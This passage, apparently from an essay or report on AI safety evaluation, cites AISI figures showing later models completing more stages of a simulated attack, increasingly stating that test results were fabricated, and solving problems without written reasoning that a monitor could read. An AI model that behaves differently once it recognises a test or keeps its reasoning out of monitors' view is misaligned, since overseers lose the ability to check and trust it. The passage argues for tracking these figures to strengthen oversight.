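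A short series of measurements is sometimes enough to justify action. In AISI's exercises, the share of runs that reached the last stage of an attack was 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Three points don't establish a trend, and the 32% figure is hard to interpret because Astra frequently stated that its results were fabricated. But a developer that had seen the first two figures would have had good reason to examine Astra closely before giving it internet access.

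Developers can also track how well their other defenses are holding up. In AISI's exercises, the share of runs that included a statement that the results were fabricated rose from under 10% for GPT-5.5 to 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 89% for GPT-6 Astra, so simulated tests are losing value for these models. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how well they oversee their AI agents' actions. A developer that tracks such figures can strengthen a monitor, or stop relying on a test, before a severe act exposes the weakness.
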